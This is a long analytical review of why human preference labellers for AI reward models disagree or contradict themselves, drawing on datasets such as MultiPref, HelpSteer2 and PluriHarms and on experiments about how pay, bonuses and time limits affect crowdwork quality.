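*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looked for the causes of disagreement in two datasets made up mostly of real users' requests. MultiPref contains 10,000 preference pairs, each judged by four labellers who could call a tie. HelpSteer2 contains 12,000 pairs, and three to five labellers scored each response separately for helpfulness, so the paper treated the response a labeller scored higher as that labeller's choice. The paper counted a pair as disputed if labellers favoured opposite responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. This was the case for 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

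The researchers then read samples of disputed pairs and sorted the apparent causes into ten categories. A pair could have more than one cause, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The request has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
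| Style | Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both responses refuse | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False or broken output | 14% | 24% |

The refusal categories matter most for harmlessness. In MultiPref, labellers disagreed four times as often when comparing two refusals as when comparing a refusal with an answer. One prompt asked why Latinos were privileged. One response said that Latinos, like everyone, can experience both privilege and oppression, while the other apologised and rejected the assumption. More time would not give a labeller a rule for deciding which approach is better. HelpSteer2 had almost no disputes of this kind, perhaps because fewer of its prompts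 led to refusals.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste rather than mistakes. But they inferred the causes from the text, so their evidence shows that the disputed pairs contained something to disagree about, but not that this divided the labellers. When three of the researchers sorted the same 50 pairs from each dataset, their agreement was moderate (kappa 0.59 and 0.58). Two responses often differ in length even when everyone prefers the same one, so showing that length causes disputes would require checking how often it differs in undisputed pairs.

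Careless labelling can't be seen in the responses, so this method would miss much of it. If each of MultiPref's four labellers picked the worse response on 10% of clear pairs, 34% of those pairs would have at least one vote for each response. That is not far below the 39% the researchers found, although their definition also required a preference that was more than slight. Careless mistakes are a less convincing explanation for the pairs on which labellers strongly preferred opposite responses, which made up 11% of MultiPref and 15% of HelpSteer2.

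Whatever their cause, these disagreements have little effect on the scores that ordinary reward models give. When Zhang and colleagues trained such a model on combined HelpSteer2 scores, it predicted an average gap of 1.57 points between responses when labellers agreed and 1.22 points when they were divided. An assistant trained with this kind of model would be rewarded almost as strongly for taking one side of a dispute as for giving a response that labellers agreed was better.

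### When the same person gives different scores

Different tastes can explain a split between two people, but not why one person gives the same response different scores. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many labels don't reflect a real preference at all. They draw on decades of survey research, including a 1964 study by Philip Converse, in which people asked the same political questions at different times often gave unrelated answers. Ghafouri and colleagues divide labels into four types:

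- **Non-attitudes** come from people who have no view but answer because the task requires it. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.
- **Constructed preferences** are judgements that people put together from whatever stands out at the time. One person gave a chatbot's neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and later 54, perhaps seeing it first as balanced and then as evasive.
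- **Measurement artifacts** come from problems with the task or from inattention. When a chatbot merely repeated the user's message, one person gave it 47 on one occasion and 1 on another.
- **Genuine preferences** reflect real views, though these may still be unsettled. One person gave a chatbot 63 and then 85 for agreeing with a political statement about insurrection.

The researchers would exclude non-attitudes, ask better questions to reduce constructed preferences, and fix the task or screen the labellers to prevent artifacts. They would train at full weight only on genuine preferences. Non-attitudes and constructed preferences are both judgements made up on the spot, but they differ in whether the response offers any reasonable basis for a preference.

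To find out how common inconsistency is, Ghafouri and colleagues searched two datasets for similar items that the same person had scored. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses during conversations. In PluriHarms, from Li, Mire and colleagues' *PLURIHARMS* (2026), 100 people each rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues counted two scores as inconsistent if they were at least 15 points apart. By this measure, 136 of 683 near-duplicate pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 similar pairs in PluriHarms (35.7%) had inconsistent scores.

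### How many of the conflicts are real

The 15-point threshold is a low bar for what counts as a conflict. The researchers chose it because it is about one standard deviation of the shifts in a person's scores. If those shifts follow a normal curve centred on zero, about 32% will be larger than that. Much of the measured inconsistency could therefore be ordinary imprecision on a 100-point scale, where few people can reliably tell a 60 from a 70.

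Only 65 of the 136 conflicting PRISM pairs had identical prompts and responses. In the other 71, the prompt, the response or both differed, so a different score may have been reasonable. The inconsistency rate also depends on which pairs the researchers include. When they checked their method on a much larger pool of 43,933 PRISM pairs, 55% were inconsistent.

The PluriHarms figure has a bigger problem. All 673 comparisons come from seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers themselves judged that in four of those pairs the two prompts were not equally harmful. In one pair, for example, the first prompt asked how to gain the trust of children under 12 online, and the second asked the same about 14- to 16-year-olds. The researchers expected people to score the first higher. In 106 of the 240 supposed conflicts, people had put the two prompts in the expected order, with a gap of more than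 15 points, which is evidence of careful judgement rather than inconsistency.

The three pairs that the researchers considered equivalent give a fairer test. The two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of these comparisons. In the most extreme case, one person scored two requests for dangerous changes to a nuclear reactor at 100 and 0. But these requests may not have seemed equivalent to everyone, since one mentioned ignoring alarms and the other maximising power output. Their average scores were 79.6 and 64.7. Many people may have found the second less alarming, which would be a shared reaction to the wording rather than individual inconsistency.

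People also sometimes reversed the expected order. In 7.9% of comparisons on the four unequal pairs, they scored the less harmful prompt more than 15 points higher. One person rated a request for a story about children tormenting a cat at 100 and a more graphic version at 6. Someone who confused the two ends of the scale could have given the same scores.

Ghafouri and colleagues sorted only 44 cases into their four types, all from PRISM and each involving the same prompt, response and model. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine preference. The three "Hello" scores could account for three of the 44 cases, because they form three conflicting pairs.

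The types also depend heavily on the content. The researchers classified all 18 conflicts over generic exchanges as non-attitudes, because they could think of no plausible reason to prefer one score to another. But someone who clicked carelessly on "Hello" would look exactly like someone with no opinion about it. The researchers acknowledge that they can't observe what people were thinking, and that a sample containing only conflicts can't show how common each type is overall.

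### Inconsistent or just lenient?

Ghafouri and colleagues claim that inconsistency biases safety labels. They split the PluriHarms participants at the median for consistency and found that the less consistent half rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average. The correlation between a person's inconsistency and their average harm rating was −0.65.

To measure inconsistency, the researchers grouped prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated how much a person's scores varied within each theme. They then divided this by the variation expected in the same number of that person's ratings drawn at random. They treated a high ratio as a sign of unstable judgement, although the measure doesn't use repeated items.

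But prompts on the same theme were not equally harmful, because PluriHarms covers a range from harmless to extreme by design. Suppose five prompts about violence become steadily worse. One person scores them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, and another scores them 90, 95, 100, 100 and 100. If both use the full scale for other themes, the first person will seem less consistent, despite having followed the severity of the prompts more closely. The first person's average is also 37 points lower, so leniency is confounded with inconsistency. Separating the two would require people to rate the same prompts more than once.

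This also affects the finding that filtering out inconsistent people flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. The researchers simulated panels of five people and compared the majority labels from three groups. Keeping only the more consistent half flipped 17 of 150 labels (11%), and keeping only the less consistent half flipped 11 labels. The 18.6% figure seems to add the two together, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%.

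An 11% change would still matter, but removing half the participants is drastic, and the removed half was more lenient. Removing lenient people would flip borderline labels even if all of them were perfectly consistent. PluriHarms also contains unusually many borderline prompts, so the same filter would probably change fewer labels in an ordinary dataset. A useful comparison would be to remove equally lenient people whose repeated ratings were consistent.

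### Attention, traits and topics

Inattention is a simpler explanation for many of these results. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that conflicts persist among people who passed attention checks and were consistent on clear items, and that wording and content affect how often conflicts occur. This is a reasonable argument against blaming a few careless workers, but attention also varies between items. Someone can pass a check and then lose focus during a dull exchange, which would produce more conflicts on generic content. The data aren't enough to determine how much of the conflict comes from inattention, though inattention doesn't explain all of it.

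PluriHarms also tested whether personal traits predict who will be inconsistent. Demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation among 97 participants. Of the remaining variation in the inconsistency ratio, differences between people accounted for about 11% and differences between themes for about half. Recruiting people with particular backgrounds would therefore do little to improve consistency by this measure. The effect of theme is harder to interpret, because some themes may contain a wider range of prompts.

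Labellers' traits are a poor guide to how consistent they are, so an employer who wants to know has to test them. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. In their example, repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, but this is only enough to find severe problems. If a labeller's true consistency is 80%, a test with 20 repeats has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

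### Choosing again after three days

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studied whether people like chatbots to use personal information about them, and directly tested whether labellers gave the same preference judgements twice. Prolific workers earned $14 an hour to compare responses to their own past ChatGPT queries, one of which drew on their personal details and one of which did not. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

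When labellers repeated 75 comparisons, they preferred the same response in 51 of them (68%). They chose the same response again 74% of the time (34 of 46) if they had first called it "much better", and 59% of the time (17 of 29) if they had called it "slightly better". The researchers then used only strong preferences to test their models.

With 75 comparisons, this result has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, and more if some of the ten people were much less consistent than others. The gap between strong and slight preferences fits common sense but could be due to chance in a sample this small. The repeat session also seems to have allowed "about the same" as an answer, so some of the 24 mismatches may have been ties rather than reversals, and a move from "slightly better" to "about the same" is only a small change.

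The test did not concern safety, so consistency on harmlessness could be higher or lower. The people were judging answers to their own questions, so they probably understood what they wanted better than a crowdworker reading a stranger's conversation. But both responses came from the same capable model, and the choice often depended on how much personal detail felt appropriate.

Other tasks produce much steadier judgements. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked people to rate how similar two responses were, then showed them some pairs again after a long delay and in reverse order. Individuals were highly consistent with their own earlier ratings but disagreed with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61 for similarity of form and only 0.33 for similarity of meaning. People may have had different but stable ideas of what it means for two responses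 to say the same thing, and carelessness is unlikely to explain the disagreements.

### Why repeat consistency limits agreement

People who often change their own answers can't agree reliably with anyone else. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) makes this point using Krippendorff's three kinds of reliability: stability (agreement with oneself), reproducibility (agreement with others) and accuracy (agreement with a standard). Low stability reduces both reproducibility and accuracy.

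A simple model, in which labellers choose afresh each time they see a pair, shows how large the effect can be. A labeller who leans 80 to 20 towards one response repeats their choice 68% of the time, the same rate as in the three-day test. By the same calculation, two such labellers agree 68% of the time if they lean the same way, but only 32% of the time if they lean in opposite directions. In this model, agreement between two people, averaged over many pairs, cannot exceed the average of their repeat consistencies.

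Different causes can produce the same agreement rate. The 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers could come from people who each choose their preferred response 80% of the time, and whose preferences differ on one pair in seven. It could also come from people who never change their minds but disagree on 37% of the pairs. Asking people to judge the same pairs again would distinguish these cases, because they would repeat their choice 68% of the time in the first and 100% in the second. An employer could raise agreement in the first case by helping people judge more consistently or by combining several votes, but more careful judging would not raise it in the second.

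Labellers who are retested may remember their earlier choice and repeat it, which makes them look more consistent than they are and the limit on agreement look higher than it is. A long delay and a reversed order reduce this effect. But even a perfect repeat test can't be used to tell whether labellers disagree because they hold different values or because they read a criterion differently. If one labeller always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both will be consistent, but they will keep disagreeing with each other until the instructions say which meaning applies.

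### How background predicts harm ratings

If values cause much of the disagreement about harm, people's backgrounds might predict their ratings. DICES was designed to study this, with labellers spread across age and ethnic groups. Aroyo and colleagues found that some characteristics mattered more than others, but which ethnic group agreed most depended on the measure. Latine labellers agreed with one another significantly more than other groups did by a standard reliability coefficient, while White labellers agreed significantly more by the share who chose the most popular answer. Both are measures of agreement within a group, not of how strictly the group judged responses.

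Professional background has a clearer effect in the same data. The safety experts' label differed from the crowd's majority label for 34% of conversations. In 30% the experts said unsafe and the crowd said safe, and in 4% the reverse happened. The majority rule probably accounts for some of this gap. Only about a third of individual ratings were "unsafe", so many responses that a large minority rated unsafe would still have counted as safe. Experts can also disagree among themselves, as psychiatrists with different clinical approaches did in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026).

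PluriHarms gives more precise figures on how personal traits relate to harm ratings. Li and colleagues paid participants $15 an hour and recorded their demographics, values, empathy and familiarity with AI. People who had experienced more online toxicity or used social media more often tended to rate prompts as more harmful. Men, liberals and people with more education tended to give lower ratings. Race, income, religion and sexual orientation did not significantly predict ratings by themselves.

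Together, the traits explained 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the researchers allowed for interactions between them. Features of the prompts explained 27.3%. If ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points, the 2.3% figure means that someone whose predicted harshness is one standard deviation above average would score a prompt about 5 points higher than average.

Li and colleagues rightly point out that most of the variation comes from differences between prompts, which limits how much traits can explain. Correcting for this makes only a modest difference. If prompts accounted for half of all the variation, traits alone would still explain less than 5% of the rest. All the participants were based in the United States, so the study can't show how much ratings differ between countries.

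The language model GPT-4.1 predicted a participant's ratings more accurately from that person's ratings of 100 other prompts than from the whole group's average ratings. Its predictions were off by about 20 points on average with the person's own ratings and about 25 with the group's. People therefore have stable rating habits that the group average doesn't capture. Some of these habits may reflect values, but others may come from how people use the scale, since one person may give 60 where another with the same view gives 80. Subtracting each person's average score before making the predictions would show how much of the improvement comes from general leniency and how much from differences over particular harms.

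## Experiments on whether higher pay improves work

If carelessness causes some of the disagreement between labellers, higher pay might reduce that disagreement. In existing projects, differences in pay come with differences in workers and tasks, so the best evidence comes from experiments that randomly assign different pay rates to people doing the same task.

Higher pay can affect who accepts a job, how much work they do and how carefully they do it. An employer who doubles the rate and gets better labels may have motivated the same people to try harder or attracted more careful people. Experimenters can separate these effects by assigning the pay after people have signed up. The tasks in the experiments below include finding typos, sorting photographs and answering IQ questions. None of the tasks involved choosing between two model responses, so the experiments are only indirect evidence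 about preference labelling.

### Who takes the job and how much they do

Higher pay most reliably increases the amount of work people do. In an experiment by Mason and Watts (2009), people put shuffled traffic-camera photographs, taken two seconds apart, back in order, which was hard when traffic was slow. According to The Penn Gazette's *The “Dark Matter” of Social Interaction*, a report of a lecture by Watts, the researchers assigned each person to one of three levels of pay without telling them. People who were paid more did more sorting but were no more accurate.

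Mason and Watts explained this by anchoring, the tendency to judge a number against the first one seen. People on the higher rate thought the work was worth more, so they felt no better rewarded than people on the lower rate. *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* (2013) similarly found that the size of a bonus made no difference by itself. But when workers did two similar tasks in a row, quality and effort rose if the second bonus was larger and fell if it was smaller. A raise might therefore improve the work of labellers who remember the old rate more than that of new recruits.

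Horton and Chilton (2010), in *The Labor Economics of Paid Crowdsourcing*, measured only the quantity of work. Their workers clicked back and forth between two targets, and each block of ten clicks paid less than the one before. Total earnings approached a limit of 10 cents in one group and 30 cents in the other. The better-paid group completed 24 blocks on average and the other group 20, so tripling the pay increased output by about a fifth. Higher pay also reduced the share of workers who stopped before ten blocks from 45% to 27%.

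A dataset's quality can change when the same people do more work, even if nobody becomes more or less careful. Suppose one labeller is right on 85% of pairs and another on 60%, and each judges 100 pairs. The combined labels are 72.5% accurate. If a raise leads only the weaker labeller to do more, judging 300 pairs instead of 100, accuracy falls to 66%. Watts saw a version of this in his experiment, where the money led people who were already doing badly to submit more poor work. An employer can prevent this by capping the number of pairs per person.

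Pay also affects how easily a project recruits workers. Literat collected 4,200 written and visual submissions on Mechanical Turk and found that higher pay and bonuses encouraged people to accept the task, while other measures made the submissions more creative. *The Hidden Cost of Using Amazon Mechanical Turk for Research* (Saravanos, Zervoudakis and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier study that offered 2, 10 or 50 cents for a five-minute task. Recruitment took longer at the lower rates, but the data were of similar quality. Most of the studies the paper reviews found no link between pay and quality, although one that compared $4, $8 and $10 an hour found that higher pay generally produced better results.

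### An extra dollar for finding typos

*Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015) provides the most detailed evidence on whether pay affects how carefully people work. The researchers asked 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers to proofread an article of 500 to 700 words containing 20 planted typos. Everyone accepted the job for 50 cents and only then learned of any extra pay, so the extra pay could not affect who signed up. Some workers got nothing more, some got an extra dollar however well they did, and some got the dollar only if they found at least 75% of the typos that other workers had found.

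Workers offered the extra dollar found 1.3 more typos on average than those paid 50 cents, whether the dollar was a flat raise or a conditional bonus. The bonus was much cheaper because only about half of the workers earned it. Average pay was $0.97 with the bonus and $1.50 with the flat raise. Each additional typo found therefore cost about 36 cents in extra pay with the bonus and 77 cents with the raise.

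The gain from the flat raise is surprising because contract theory predicts that workers won't take more care for a payment that doesn't depend on the result. Ho and colleagues suggest that workers thought the payment did depend on the result. Clients on Mechanical Turk could reject poor work, and a worker with $1.50 at stake had more to lose than one with 50 cents.

To test whether the raise worked through fear of rejection, the researchers told half of the workers that they would receive the base payment if they found a single typo, and planted one in the first few lines. Among workers offered no bonus, this guarantee reduced the number of typos found by 1.5, so fear of rejection had probably been keeping people careful. But it doesn't seem to explain the effect of the raise. If it were the main reason, the raise should have had a much smaller effect on workers with the guarantee, yet the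 published differences imply that those given the extra dollar still found about 1.5 more typos than those without it.

Goodwill is another possible reason. Ho and colleagues partly tested this with a different task, in which workers marked whether the images in each of 20 pairs were identical. A surprise bonus of $1 worked no better than an advance offer of $1.50, so the pleasure of a surprise didn't matter. This comparison can't rule out that people work harder for an employer who pays well from the start.

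The image task also compared pay offers made before the work began. Most workers would have chosen a $1.50 job over a 50-cent one if both had been posted, so the researchers paid people 5 cents to join a contact list, picked 800 of them, and showed each person only one offer. The number who completed the task didn't differ significantly between offers. Workers offered a flat $1.50 gave more correct answers than those offered 50 cents, and workers who could earn a dollar for getting 80% of the pairs right did best.

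Both rates amounted to low hourly pay. Ho and colleagues set the lower rate at 50 cents per task to yield about $6 an hour, but the tasks took 8.8 minutes on average, so it came to $3.41. At the same speed, the higher rate comes to just over $10 an hour. The experiments therefore don't show what would happen if an employer raised hourly pay from $20 to $40.

### Choosing the size of the bonus and the target

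When Ho and colleagues offered workers a bonus of 5 cents, 50 cents or a dollar for finding 75% of the typos, only the two larger bonuses clearly helped. Each extra dollar led workers to find about 1.4 more typos. Small bonuses may also explain why Shaw, Horton and Chen found little difference in 2011 between fourteen ways of motivating workers, since their bonuses for good work were 3 cents on top of 30 cents.

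The target mattered less, provided it wasn't too high. Targets of 25% and 75% of the typos found by others each led people to find just over one more typo, though the evidence for the 25% target was weaker. A target of 100% had no significant effect, perhaps because some people thought they couldn't reach it and gave up.

The wording of a target can do more harm than its level. Some workers had to find "at least 5 typos" to earn a bonus, which is almost the same as 25% of 20, but they found 1.9 fewer than workers given the percentage. By subtraction, they also found about 0.8 fewer than workers with no bonus. People who didn't know how many typos there were may have taken five as the expected standard. Telling labellers that they need 40 matches out of 50 could lower their standard in the same way, in addition to the drop in effort that contract theory predicts.

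### Tasks on which more effort does not help

Ho and colleagues offered the same one-dollar bonus on two transcription tasks and found no significant improvement in either.

| Task | Workers | Condition for the $1 bonus | Effect of the bonus | Did people who took longer do better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding typos | 1,000 across all pay schemes | Find 75% of the typos others found | 1.3 more typos | Yes |
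| Comparing images | 800 invited, across all pay schemes | Judge 80% of pairs correctly | More correct answers | Yes |
| Transcribing handwriting | 220 | Get 90% of the words right in one of two images | No significant change from 95.2% accuracy | No |
| Transcribing accented speech | 400 | Get 80%, 85% or 90% of the words right | No significant change from 75.4% accuracy | No |

The two failures probably have different causes. Most of the handwriting was easy to read, so workers had almost no room to improve. The bonus may have helped slightly on the harder of the two images, where accuracy was 93.5% compared with 92.3%. Workers had plenty of room to improve on the speech, but listening again doesn't help someone who can't understand the accent.

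Ho and colleagues conclude from these results that bonuses help only where extra effort produces better work. They recommend a small pilot at fixed pay to see whether people who take longer do better. This test is cheap but imperfect, because conscientious people may both work slowly and do well. Four tasks are too few to establish the rule, although it fits earlier laboratory studies that Ho and colleagues cite.

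### When a small payment is worse than none

Most of these experiments compare lower pay with higher pay. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All*, also compared small payments with none, and found that a small payment could make performance worse. Their 1998 working paper, *Pay Enough*, lists every participant's score. At the University of Haifa, 160 students each received 60 shekels (about $17) to spend 45 minutes on 50 questions from a university entrance test. Three of the four groups of 40 were also paid for each correct answer.

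| Payment per correct answer | Average score out of 50 | Students who scored below 16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4 | 6 of 40 |
| 0.1 shekels (3 cents) | 23.1 | 11 of 40 |
| 1 shekel (29 cents) | 34.7 | None |
| 3 shekels (86 cents) | 34.1 | None |

Tripling the piece rate from 1 shekel to 3 made no difference to scores, so the students were probably already doing their best. The smallest payment seems to have lowered scores mainly by making more students give up. Eight of the 40 students on that rate got no answers right, compared with four of those with no piece rate. Leaving out everyone who scored below 16 reduces the gap between these two groups from 5.3 points to 2.4.

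Gneezy and Rustichini found the same pattern when 90 pairs of teenagers collected money for charity. Pairs with no commission raised an average of 239 shekels, those promised 1% raised 154, and those promised 10% raised 219. The researchers suggest that people offered any money see the work as a paid job and decide whether the pay is worth the effort, while people offered none work for other reasons, such as a sense of duty.

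The finding that small payments reduce performance is well known but uncertain. If small payments had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 9% of the time in the test and about 10% of the time in the charity collection. The charity collection also tried each pay arrangement on only two groups of 15 pairs each, so one unusually keen group could have affected the result.

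Rustichini later failed to repeat the finding with a different test. In *Work for Image and Work for Pay*, Dessí and Rustichini (2011) gave 278 students in Toulouse 27 questions from a pattern-based IQ test. Students averaged 18.0 correct answers for a flat €15, 18.2 for €15 plus one cent per correct answer, and 19.4 for €1 per correct answer with no flat payment. None of these differences was significant. A fourth group, paid only one cent per correct answer, also averaged 18.2. A student with 18 correct answers therefore earned €18 at €1 per answer, €15 at the flat rate and 18 cents at one cent per answer.

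Students paid €1 per answer took significantly longer than those paid a flat €15, so the payment per answer seems to have made them try harder, with little effect on their scores. Dessí and Rustichini think the students wanted to do well anyway, because this was a rare chance to test their intelligence against their peers.

In a second experiment, 81 of the students took a shorter test, and other students decided how much to pay them. This time, higher piece rates improved scores, mainly among those who had done well on the first test. The researchers had drawn attention to money by explaining the different payments in the first experiment, and the novelty of an IQ test had probably worn off. The second test is closer to preference labelling, because the task is no longer novel by the thousandth pair.

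The Haifa result is most relevant to labelling employers who add an accuracy bonus to an hourly wage, since the students also had a flat payment before the piece rate. A few cents per correct gold question might have no effect, or might make the work feel less like a duty. Managers may not expect this. When Gneezy and Rustichini offered 53 other students a payment based on a test-taker's success, 46 gave up some of it to fund the smallest piece rate.

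### High pay does not guarantee attention

Saravanos and colleagues offered unusually high pay to some of Mechanical Turk's best-rated workers. All 564 were based in the United States and held the platform's Masters qualification, with at least 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of 98% or more. They read a description of an invented technology product and answered a long questionnaire. Each worker received $3.41 or $4.19, depending on the questionnaire's length, which implied between $22 and $25 an hour.

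Even so, 126 of them (22.3%) failed at least one of three attention checks. The logic check used statements such as preferring to eat fruit rather than paper. People failed the time check if they finished in less than 70% of the expected time, and the honesty check if they didn't "strongly agree" with both of its statements about having paid enough attention.

That last rule makes the headline figure hard to interpret, because the honesty check accounted for 94 failures and a modest person who merely agreed would have failed it. The logic check was failed by 31 people and the time check by 27, with some overlap, so at most 52 people (9%) failed either of them, still a noticeable share of a highly selected and well-paid group.

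The study shows that high pay and good ratings together don't eliminate inattention. It can't show whether the pay reduced inattention, because everyone earned a high rate. Workers on $5 an hour might have failed 40% of the time, which would suggest that the high pay helped a lot, or the same 22%, which would suggest that it made no difference.

### Bonuses without an answer key

The bonuses that worked best rewarded people for finding typos or spotting differences between images. In both tasks, the researchers knew the right answers, so they could tell whether extra effort had improved the work. Preference pairs usually have no answer key, which makes it harder to reward accurate labels and to measure whether a bonus improved them.

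An employer could pay a bonus for correct answers to gold questions, but these questions have to be clear-cut. Labellers may already get nearly all of them right, as the handwriting workers did, so a bonus would have little room to improve their accuracy.

Whether effort helps probably depends on the pair of responses. If one contains a wrong drug dose, a careful reader may catch it, but extra care may not help a crowdworker who doesn't know the correct dose and can't look it up. When both responses are polite refusals, there may be no further difference to find. A bonus that helps labellers catch factual errors could therefore have no effect on many harmlessness judgements.

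Employers can also base a worker's bonus on other workers' answers. In Shaw, Horton and Chen's experiment, summarised in *Designing Incentives Inexpert Human Raters*, workers were most accurate when their pay depended on how well they predicted others' answers. *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* tests the peer truth serum, a bonus designed to correct mistakes that many workers share, and reports accuracy gains of up to 80%. These results are encouraging for questions with right answers, but on disputed preference pairs such bonuses could lead labellers to report the popular view instead of their own.

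In a direct test, researchers would recruit labellers first, then assign their pay at random and have everyone judge the same mixture of pairs. Repeated pairs could show whether higher pay made choices more consistent, and an independent panel could judge pairs that depend on facts. Each pay group would need about 1,400 repeated pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in repeat consistency from 80% to 84%, and more if a few people judged most of them.

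### Fair pay as a separate question

There is a case for paying labellers decently whether or not it improves their work. Williamson, in *On the Ethics of Crowdsourced Research*, notes that many people on Mechanical Turk worked long hours for very low wages and relied on the income for basic needs. On this view, an experiment in which 2 cents bought the same quality as 50 cents shows that an employer can pay 2 cents without losing quality, but it doesn't show that workers deserve no more than that.

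The main argument against higher pay is its cost. Moss, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023) note in *Is it ethical to use Mechanical Turk for behavioral research?* that researchers adopted the platform partly because it was affordable. At five cents a judgement, $10,000 buys 200,000 judgements, and at ten cents it buys half as many. A small research group might have to abandon a project or accept less certain results, but a team that needs 2,000 judgements would pay only $100 more at the higher rate.

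## How the time allowed for a judgement affects it

When a piece rate is based on too little time per judgement, labellers must either accept a lower hourly wage or read less of each response. If they read less, they will miss errors in the parts they skip, even if they are offered a bonus for accuracy.

### How long it takes to read a pair

Brysbaert (2019) reviewed 190 studies in *How many words do we read per minute?* and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. Most people read between 175 and 300 words a minute, and people reading in a second language are slower. At the average speed, a labeller can read 79 words in the 20 seconds expected per judgement in *Elephant in the Room*.

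The average pair in Anthropic's helpfulness data is more than four times as long. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025), a study of how labellers read, drew 1,000 of these pairs at random after excluding the longest 10%. The prompt, including any earlier turns of the conversation, averaged 84 words, and the two responses averaged 142 and 130. The table shows how long these texts take to read at 238 words a minute, and at 450, an older estimate of skimming speed that Brysbaert reports.

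| Text | Words | Normal reading | Skimming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest pair in the sample | 52 | 13 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Two average responses without the prompt | 272 | 69 seconds | 36 seconds |
| Average pair with its prompt | 356 | 90 seconds | 47 seconds |
| Longest pair in the sample | 825 | 208 seconds | 110 seconds |

To finish the average pair in 20 seconds, a labeller would have to read 1,068 words a minute. Brysbaert cites a 2016 review which concluded that nobody can read faster than 1,000 words a minute without a severe loss of understanding. Five cents a pair comes to $9 an hour if each pair takes 20 seconds, but only $2 an hour at normal reading speed. Harmlessness pairs may take less time if more of them contain short refusals.

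Checking a response takes longer than reading it. If a labeller spends one minute looking up a doubtful claim, the average pair takes two and a half minutes, and testing a few lines of code could easily take longer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), people checking a model's answers to questions used the full three minutes they were allowed. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) reports an average of 419 seconds, about seven minutes, for a simple choice between two long responses to deliberately difficult queries.

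Comparing two responses also requires about twice as much reading as rating one. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people took about 10 seconds to rate an image caption and were not significantly faster at comparing two. In the study by Yang and colleagues, however, lawyers were more than twice as fast at comparing documents as at scoring them against a marking scheme.

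### Skimming and shared text

Labellers may not need to read every word. Anthropic's original crowdworkers took part in the conversations they judged, so they already knew the prompt and had only the responses to read. The two responses may also share wording. If a third of the second repeated the first, the labeller could skip 43 words and save about 11 seconds. The first sentence may be enough to show that a response is harmful if it opens with instructions for a crime, but the labeller has to read further if it opens with a warning and gives the instructions later.

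De Langis and colleagues recorded what labellers read by blurring the text on the screen until they moved the mouse over it. Each of the 300 Prolific workers judged 10 pairs of responses, and three people judged each pair. The workers often skipped words near the end of a response, especially the one they rejected, so many had apparently decided partway through.

Even so, they took much longer than 20 seconds. They spent roughly 325 milliseconds per word on the responses, so two average responses took 88 seconds if that average covers every word, or about 50 seconds if it covers only the words they paused on. Some workers complained that the mouse tracking slowed them down, so they would probably have been faster on an ordinary page.

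Pairs of workers who agreed had read about the same share of the words as pairs who disagreed (58% and 57%). De Langis and colleagues infer that skimming does not necessarily harm quality. But if two people both stop before a false claim in the last paragraph, they may well agree on the wrong response. To detect that kind of mistake, researchers would need response pairs with known errors near the end. De Langis and colleagues suggest asking comprehension questions about the later parts of responses, which would encourage labellers to finish them.

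### Experiments with time limits

Time limits do the most harm when the answer depends on text that people have no time to read. In *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a test of reading comprehension, Mechanical Turk workers answered questions about articles of 1,500 to 6,000 words. One group saw the question, had 40 seconds to skim or search the article, and then five more seconds to choose one of four answers. The other group read the whole article with no time limit.

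Most of the hurried workers answered incorrectly on 49.9% of the questions in the final dataset. They earned a 20-cent bonus for each correct answer, and their bonuses averaged $1.03 per ten questions, which implies that individuals were right about 52% of the time, about twice the rate expected from guessing. Without a time limit, the majority answer of three people was correct on 93.5% of a sample of questions.

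This gap overstates what a 20-second limit would do to preference labels. Forty seconds of normal reading covers about 4% of an average *QuALITY* article, while 20 seconds covers 22% of an average preference pair. Pang and colleagues also paid the question writers extra for questions that people could answer only without a time limit. And a majority vote of three people would be more accurate than one person's answer even if they all had the same amount of time.

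*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022) made a smaller change to the time limit, raising it from 60 to 90 seconds for some questions after workers said they had too little time to read. Accuracy was higher with the longer limit.

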